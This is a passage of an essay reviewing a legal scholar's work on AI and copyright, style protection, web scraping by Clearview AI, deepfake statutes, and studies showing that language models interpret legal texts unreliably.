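The strategy depends on AI companies responding to pressure by seeking reform for everyone, but they have two easier options. One is to pay, as Anthropic did in its settlement, and a company that can afford licences may come to favour a rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Some scholars doubt that paying is possible on the necessary scale. Lemley and Casey (2021), in *Fair Learning*, argue that a training set has so many owners that enforcing their copyrights would stop the use altogether unless legislators stepped in. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, told the court in the OpenAI litigation that licensing at internet scale is impossible. Both offer this as a reason to find fair use, but Sobel's plan also depends on it, because a company that cannot buy permission has to go to Congress.

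Once there, it can ask for an exemption of its own. This is the plan's weakest point, and the evidence is in Sobel's earlier work. Japan's exception covers information processing and the European ones cover text and data mining, but neither makes it cheaper for a person to read a novel. The American levy law he admired in 2017 protected the makers of digital recorders and their customers but left the rest of copyright law unchanged. Publishers would also prefer a narrow bargain, because it would bring in money from AI companies and preserve their rights against everyone else. Sobel says an accelerationist would refuse such a deal, but scholars and readers cannot veto it.

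Buccafusco likes the essay and thinks every scholar in the field should read it, but he finds that it says too little about which reforms to seek and the politics of getting them. He adds that Sobel admits these limits. *Copyright Ma(r)ximalism!*, a response on the Indian law blog SpicyIP, is more doubtful. Its author finds the argument tempting because India had just blocked Sci-Hub, a site where many researchers in India read papers they cannot afford. But he sees no reason why foreign technology companies would campaign for Indian readers, and he fears that strict enforcement would leave the country with strict copyright and nothing else.

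The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, defends the approach that Sobel wants scholars to abandon. *EFF to Courts* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) compares the alarm over AI with earlier panics. The composer John Philip Sousa claimed in 1906 that player pianos and gramophones would destroy musical composition, and film studios later said much the same of the video recorder. Noble and McSherry conclude that courts should be wary of rewriting copyright for a new technology, and that doing so would protect existing gatekeepers more than artists. Sousa's case supports their argument less than it seems to, because in 1909 Congress gave composers a fixed royalty on piano rolls and records, the kind of paid use that Sobel recommended in 2019. But it doesn't support accelerationism either, because Congress again dealt with one technology and left the wider system intact.

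The foundation's other argument concerns who gets hurt before the law is reformed. McSherry and Noble (2026), in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, point out that the OpenAI litigation affects researchers, journalists, artists and people with disabilities, none of whom are parties to it. Sobel could reply that copyright already burdens these people, but a stricter reading of fair use would add to that burden until reform came, if it came at all.

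On this evidence, strict enforcement is more likely to lead to payments to large rights holders, or to a special rule for AI, than to freer copyright for readers. The essay is stronger as a challenge to people who defend free training, since they need to explain why a person who copies to learn deserves less favorable treatment. It is also hard to reconcile with Sobel's earlier concern for authors' incomes, because a reform that let everyone learn from works more freely would leave writers with less to sell. Another article in the Chicago-Kent issue, by Martin Senftleben, is closer to Sobel's 2019 position, since it proposes removing copyright obstacles to training while ensuring that authors are paid.

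### Can copyright protect a style?

Sobel's 2017 work concentrated on the material that goes into models, but in *Elements of Style* (Sobel, 2024) he turned to their output. He had presented early versions of the research in 2018, well before image generators became popular. In the article, he attacks the slogan "you can't copyright style", which defenders of these programs often repeat. He stresses that he is describing current law, not endorsing it.

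His opening example is Hollie Mengert, an illustrator who works in animation. In October 2022 an engineering student in Canada further trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations and posted the resulting model online for anyone to download. Its pictures have different compositions from hers but look strikingly like her work.

A program can do this because of how it represents images. It learns from captioned pictures and compresses each one into a list of numbers that records the statistically important features, which a person may not be able to name. Each list marks a point in what engineers call a latent space, where similar images lie close together, and the program can turn any point back into a picture. A point midway between two images produces a new image that resembles both. Sobel compares blending two pictures pixel by pixel to gluing half an orange to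 half a pomelo, and blending them in latent space to producing a tangelo.

Artists who sued the maker of Stable Diffusion in 2023 called the model a "21st-century collage tool". Its defenders answer that it stores only mathematical representations of images. Sobel replies that a laptop's photo library also consists of mathematical representations, and that a person can infringe with a paintbrush as easily as with a photocopier. He argues that infringement depends on which parts of a work somebody has copied. In the article, he also rejects the idea that a model treats its training data as mere raw material. Matthew Sag had compared generative AI to papier-mâché, but Sobel points out that blank paper makes good papier-mâché, while a model trained on blank pages would be useless. In August 2024 he also published a short note on copyright, "facts" and generative AI.

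He defines style as the combined effect of many expressive choices. Nobody can own any one of these choices, such as the use of watercolour, but copyright can protect an original combination of them. To decide whether a copy infringes, courts ask whether it is "substantially similar" to the original in its expression. The two leading tests each have two stages. In the first, experts may break the works down into their elements. The second depends on how the works strike an ordinary person and excludes expert analysis. Style fits these tests badly because viewers notice it at once, but it tends to be lost when a lawyer analyses a picture element by element. Judges admit that they find images harder to analyse than texts, and image generators are good at reproducing the kind of likeness that judges find hardest to explain.

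Sobel's main example of a court protecting style is *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987). Saul Steinberg had drawn a *New Yorker* cover showing the world as a self-centred New Yorker sees it, with Manhattan large in the foreground, the rest of the country as a beige rectangle beyond the Hudson, and Japan, Russia and China tiny on the horizon. Columbia's film poster showed Manhattan from the other side, with different landmarks and the film's characters in front. The judge still ruled for Steinberg without a trial. He wrote that "style is one ingredient of 'expression'" and noted that the two pictures shared a high viewpoint, sparse detail in the distance, handwritten lettering, and the colour and technique of the horizon. Any artist may use each of these features, but Columbia had used them all together.

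The case supports Sobel's claim that similarity of style can count towards infringement. It doesn't show that style is enough by itself, because Columbia had modelled its poster on a particular picture, and the judge also found buildings, cars and signs in the poster that a viewer could mistake for Steinberg's.

Mengert would face another difficulty. Courts normally require an artist to name the work that the defendant copied, but the program imitates her work as a whole and perhaps no single illustration. In 2016 a New York court dismissed the painter Maya Hayuk's claim that a Starbucks campaign had taken the look of several of her brightly coloured geometric paintings, because she had not shown substantial similarity to any one of them. Sobel finds that courts are less strict with other kinds of work. In 1995 a California court stopped a Honda advertisement because its hero resembled James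 Bond, whose traits the court drew from sixteen films. In 1998 the Second Circuit added together what a trivia book had taken from 84 episodes of *Seinfeld*. Sobel also observes that no appeals court has endorsed, in a binding opinion, the rule against combining works of art to show similarity.

These precedents would help Mengert only a little. The Bond films share a recurring character and the *Seinfeld* episodes belong to a continuing series, but her claim would rest on a manner of drawing. Sobel finds the Bond ruling unconvincing. Bracha argues in the same volume of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that an output which replicates a creator's general style, but no specific work, uses material that copyright has never protected. Under current law, Mengert would do better to find an output that closely follows one of her illustrations, or to sue over the copying of the 32 illustrations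 for training. Even Lemley and Casey, who defend most training as fair use, doubt that the defence would cover a system built to produce work like a particular artist's.

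## What has Sobel argued about privacy, speech and the use of AI to interpret law?

Copyright seldom protects the person in a photograph, so in his work on privacy Sobel looks for other laws that might. He began in 2015 with two pieces for the *Washington Post*. "FISA or Kafka", written with Alvaro Bedoya, was a quiz named after the US foreign surveillance law and the novelist. "Facial Recognition Technology Is Everywhere. It May Not Be Legal" followed three weeks later. Sobel later cited it when discussing an Illinois statute that lets people sue companies for collecting their biometric data, such as measurements of the face, without consent.

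### Web scraping and Clearview AI

In *A New Common Law of Web Scraping*, Sobel (2021) asked what people could do about Clearview AI, a startup that had put photographs of them in a face recognition database. The journalist Kashmir Hill had reported in January 2020 that the company scraped nearly three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and other sites, whose terms of service forbade this. Clearview's chief executive said the software was only for law enforcement, but reporters later found that some individuals used it to vet dinner dates and companies used it to watch their premises.

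The most obvious law to invoke was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against accessing a computer without authorisation, which also allows civil suits. But four months before Hill's story, the Ninth Circuit had narrowed it in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. LinkedIn had sent the data company hiQ a letter telling it to stop scraping public profiles. The court doubted that the Act applied to pages anyone could see, and it upheld an order that barred LinkedIn from blocking hiQ. The ruling was preliminary, but Sobel read it as holding, in effect, that scraping public pages does not violate the Act.

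Sobel thought the Act's more basic gap was that it protected platforms and not their users. Even a broad reading would have let Facebook, but not the people in the pictures, sue Clearview. He called this the "trust-your-overlords" problem because users must rely on large companies that may lack the incentive to act for them.

Sobel examined the older claims that the Ninth Circuit had said might still work against scrapers. Trespass to chattels, which covers interference with movable property such as servers, requires measurable harm in California, and the servers belong to the platform, not its users. One group of plaintiffs accused Clearview of conversion, the civil counterpart of theft, for taking their facial measurements, and the law professor Tim Wu suggested a class action for copyright infringement. Sobel found both theories strained, because Clearview had extracted facts from the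 pictures without depriving their owners of anything. He thought contract came closer, since Clearview had broken rules that everyone on the sites had accepted. But users' contracts are with the platform, so in almost every state they had no clear claim against Clearview.

He compared her position with that of Abigail Roberson, whose photograph a flour company printed on about 25,000 advertisements without her consent. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis had argued that English cases decided on grounds of property and contract really protected a right to privacy. New York's highest court rejected that right in Roberson's case in 1902, and the state legislature then created one by statute. In 1905 Georgia's supreme court recognised the right without a statute. Sobel doubted that a modern legislature would respond as New York's had, so he wanted judges to follow Georgia's example.

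The claim he proposed is the "tort of bad faith breach of terms of service". A user could win damages from a scraper if:

1. both of them had agreed to the platform's terms;
2. the scraper wilfully broke one of those terms;
3. the term was a material one;
4. the scraper knew that this would harm the user, or recklessly ignored the risk.

Sobel derived this tort from two lines of decisions by the California Supreme Court. In one, the court held that contracts for socially important services can create duties to outsiders. In the other, it allowed tort damages when somebody breaks certain important contracts in bad faith. He told the Chicago Policy Review, for *To Protect Privacy Rights on the Internet, Common Law Needs a Reboot* (2021), that the tort "wouldn't be a dramatic departure from court norms". That description is generous, because he combined two doctrines to provide a remedy that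 neither provides alone.

The tort also leaves much of the power with the platforms. If a platform allowed scraping, or sold the photographs itself, its users would have no claim. A scraper that never agreed to the terms would also escape liability, and some courts have refused to enforce terms that a website merely posts. Sobel also addressed a free speech objection, which arises because journalists and researchers scrape websites for their work. The requirement of knowing or reckless harm would protect many of them, but perhaps not a reporter who scrapes a site to expose someone.

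The *hiQ* ruling mattered less than it first seemed to. According to *Hello, You've Been Referred Here Because You're Wrong About Web Scraping Laws* (2022), a guest post on Eric Goldman's law blog, hiQ lost almost every other key decision in the dispute, and the litigation effectively put the company out of business. This fits Sobel's prediction that claims outside the Act would regain importance.

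The tort Sobel proposed has made less progress. He lists no decision that adopts it. The Ohio court cited the article in March 2025, in *OCLC v. Anna's Archive*, a library organisation's suit over the scraping of its catalogue. OCLC owned the scraped database and already had the kinds of claim that Sobel wanted to extend to ordinary users.

### What is wrong with a labelled deepfake?

*A Real Account of Deep Fakes* (Sobel, 2026) examines realistic sexual images of events that never happened, whereas Clearview's photographs showed real ones. The article appeared in the *Michigan Law Review* two years after a draft won the Ian Kerr Award for best paper at the Privacy Law Scholars Conference.

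Earlier writers had treated deepfakes mainly as a form of deception. Chesney and Citron's *Deep Fakes* (2018) introduced them as a powerful new kind of harmful lie. Legislators adopted similar language in statutes that prohibit "digital forgeries", "false" images, or media "indistinguishable" from "authentic" recordings. By July 2025, at least 26 states penalised sexual deepfakes made or shared without consent, and Congress had passed the Take It Down Act, which covers both real and AI-generated images.

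Sobel surveyed these laws and found that they usually do not require deception. As Jacob Noti-Victor explains in his review for Jotwell, a typical statute applies to anyone who distributes a photorealistic sexual image of an identifiable person, whether or not they meant to deceive or harm, and a disclaimer is no defence.

Suppose that someone posts a sexual deepfake of a real woman without her consent, under a prominent label saying that a computer made it and that she took no part. Sobel's argument is that the older claims protecting reputation and privacy do not fit:

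- The claim for disclosing private facts requires true information, and the image reveals nothing true about her body or her life.
- Defamation requires a false statement presented as fact, but the label tells viewers that the scene is invented.
- False light, a privacy claim about offensive falsehoods, also requires a false statement.
- The right of publicity generally covers only commercial uses of a person's likeness.
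- Appropriation, a related claim concerned with dignity, generally requires that the defendant gained some advantage.

Sobel thinks the woman has suffered a real wrong, which the new laws are right to address but describe badly. It most resembles appropriation, because somebody has used her likeness without permission. The laws single out the most offensive uses, which are pornographic and manipulate a realistic image of the person rather than just mention her name. On this view, they prohibit the outrageous depiction itself, which does harm whether or not anyone believes it.

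Sobel warns that the language of fact leaves crucial ambiguities in the statutes. A defendant charged with distributing a "false" or "indistinguishable" image could argue that, because of his label, nobody could have mistaken it for a recording.

Sobel draws on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's semiotics, or study of signs, to explain how a deepfake differs from the video it imitates. Peirce distinguished an index, which points to something in the world, from an icon, which resembles something. A photograph is an index because light from the scene produced it. A drawing is an icon, since an artist can draw a scene that never took place. Sobel groups deepfakes with drawings because they depict events without recording them.

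The distinction matters because a reason for restricting records may not justify restricting depictions. A law against sharing a secretly filmed sexual video can be justified by the victim's interest in controlling facts about her life. A labelled deepfake contains no such facts, so a law against it needs another justification. The distinction is harder to apply once an image circulates, because a copy may lose its label and viewers may mistake it for a recording. Sobel's argument is strongest where the audience knows that the image is fake.

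Noti-Victor tests the argument with written sexual fantasies about real people, which American courts generally refuse to treat as crimes, however disturbing. Like a labelled deepfake, such a story can be offensive and concern an identifiable person without being presented as fact. He suggests that the realism of a deepfake might make it harmful enough to justify a ban. His one minor criticism is that Sobel could do more to show that the argument needs semiotics. This is fair, since the everyday difference between reporting an event and imagining one would support most of the argument. Peirce's terms are more useful for explaining why two images that look identical may deserve different legal treatment.

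### Older bans and the free speech problem

Sobel compares the deepfake laws with older bans on outrageous depictions that don't depend on a false statement of fact. The owner of a famous trademark can stop uses that tarnish it, even if they confuse nobody. Legislatures have banned the destruction of flags and effigies. They have also banned "morphed" child abuse imagery, in which somebody alters a picture of a real child so that it appears sexual.

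Several of the bans remain in force, but courts have treated them differently. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that Texas could not punish a protester for burning the American flag. Courts have seemed to accept, however, that the First Amendment does not protect morphed abuse imagery. Sobel objects that judges avoid the constitutional question in such challenges by treating a fictional depiction as if it were a record of fact. They cannot easily do this with a deepfake law that applies even to images labeled as fictional.

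A court would then have to decide openly how far a statute may ban expression because it is outrageous. American law disfavours such bans, because the government normally may not punish speech for being offensive. Noti-Victor concludes from this that states should defend these laws as restrictions on expression and stop presenting them as a kind of defamation law. He notes that Sobel offers no doctrinal solution. This is the main weakness of Sobel's article, because a judge who accepts the analysis must still find a reason to uphold the statute. Defendants could also use Sobel's reasoning against laws whose purpose he supports.

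In *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, published in the previous issue of the same journal, Ross (2026) argues that a pornographic deepfake often satisfies the basic elements of defamation, because it communicates something false and damaging about the victim to other people. The falsehood is that the victim posed for a nude photograph or took part in making pornography.

Ross is concerned with a different difficulty, which is that some courts ask whether a statement should lower a person's reputation as well as whether it would. A judge who believes that nobody ought to think less of a woman for appearing in pornography may dismiss her claim for fear of endorsing that prejudice. Ross replies that her reputation is still damaged.

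Ross has the better argument about images that viewers may believe, and victims can sue for defamation even if their state has no suitable statute. Her argument doesn't easily cover clearly labelled images, which Sobel uses to show what the new laws do. They also disagree about the harm. Ross considers the interests at stake fundamentally social and reputational, whereas Sobel thinks the image wrongs its subject even if her reputation is unharmed. Sobel's account better explains why a victim might object to an image that all her friends know is fake.

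### Can a language model interpret the law?

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026), published in volume 63 of the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, considers proposals to have large language models interpret legal texts or even decide cases.

Some of the proposals are modest. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman suggested that judges use language models to help interpret contracts. In an insurance dispute, Kevin Newsom, a judge on the Eleventh Circuit, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". In a later case he asked three models about the phrase "physically restrained", ten times each, and found a common core in the answers. Joshua Deahl, a judge in Washington, DC, used ChatGPT as some evidence that people commonly know it is dangerous to leave a dog in a hot car.

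Others would go further. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave the model Claude the briefs from 37 Supreme Court cases, and its decisions matched the Court's in 27. He thought Claude could already do a justice's job. Jack Kieffaber, a former clerk to Newsom, helped build an AI arbitrator that rules on whole disputes.

Grimmelmann and his co-authors argue that these methods face two gaps. The reliability gap is that small, irrelevant changes can reverse an answer. The epistemic gap is that even a stable answer may not measure what words mean.

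They tested reliability on the proponents' own examples. In one, a prenuptial agreement measured the length of a marriage up to the date when a spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. Arbel and Hoffman had checked how likely an OpenAI model was to use each word next in its answer, and found 94.72 per cent for "second" and 0.68 per cent for "first". OpenAI had since withdrawn that model, and with its successor "first" was more than twice as likely as "second". The successor's results also changed with the phrasing of the answer. "First" was more likely in "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" in "the date of the ___ filing".

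They then made the question multiple choice. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave option A a probability of 91 per cent whichever date it stood for, and Claude 3 Sonnet did much the same. However, fuller results in a footnote show that Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model, gave the second date at least 90 per cent in either order. GPT-4 models also seemed less sensitive to the order, but they were affected by names. When the authors swapped the two spouses' names, the probability that GPT-4 Turbo would immediately choose the second date changed from 18 to 49 per cent.

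For the trampoline case, the authors ran two versions of the questions 1,000 times each on a GPT-3.5 model:

| Wording of the first question | Yes | No | Non-committal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's: "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| Casual: "whats landscaping mean?" | 6.6% | 42.4% | 51.0% |

The second question, about the trampoline, was almost identical in both versions. A judge who typed casually would therefore have been far more likely to get the answer that the policy did not apply.

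Another example concerned whether "flood" included floods with human causes, a question raised by insurance claims after Hurricane Katrina. Arbel and Hoffman had measured how closely ten models associated the policy's wording with various natural and man-made events. Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the calculation, changing two technical choices separately and together. Of the four versions, two supported opposite readings of the policy, one was inconclusive, and one failed a quality check that used unrelated words.

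On the epistemic gap, the authors reject the argument that models must understand ordinary usage because they have trained on most of the internet. They point out that playing the same text to a tortoise would not make it an authority on English. Better evidence would come from comparing a model's answers with an accepted measure of meaning. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams compared GPT-3.5's answers with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. Three of their four ways of questioning the model gave significantly different results from the survey.

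Unikowsky's experiment shows how hard it is to choose a measure of how well an AI judges cases. He wrote that Claude's analysis often persuaded him more than the Supreme Court's. If so, he can no longer use the Court's decisions to test Claude's accuracy and needs another standard for good judging.

The authors' deeper objection is that a well-reasoned opinion is no longer evidence that a judge worked through the problem in good faith, because a model can write a convincing opinion for either side on request. A judge who let her pet octopus pick the winner would not have decided the case lawfully, however good the opinion she then wrote. Human judges may also settle on a result before they find the reasons for it, which makes the contrast less sharp than the authors suggest.

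They do accept several uses of language models. Judges can ask a model for counterarguments to test their own reasoning. Courts can automate routine tasks whose results they can check against known answers, such as finding defects in filings. Litigants can also present a model's output as evidence, because their opponents can challenge it. Courts already treat consumer surveys in trademark cases this way.

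Supporters' best reply is to compare the models with what judges do now. Newsom observes that judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another, whereas a judge who consults a model can publish the question and the answer. Arbel and Hoffman offer their method as a cheap aid for courts with few resources, not as a replacement for judges, and they say the techniques still need validation. Research by the law professor Kevin Tobia helps their case. He found that judges who used dictionaries or searchable collections of texts were further from ordinary people's understanding than judges who used neither. Grimmelmann and his co-authors concede that language models might outperform both tools.

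Supporters can also point out that the tests used GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, which are several generations old. The results for Claude 3 Opus suggest that some of the instability was a weakness of particular models. But a newer model that always gives the same answer could still be wrong about what ordinary readers understand. To answer the epistemic objection, supporters would have to fix their questions in advance, put them to current models, and compare the answers with surveys of ordinary readers.
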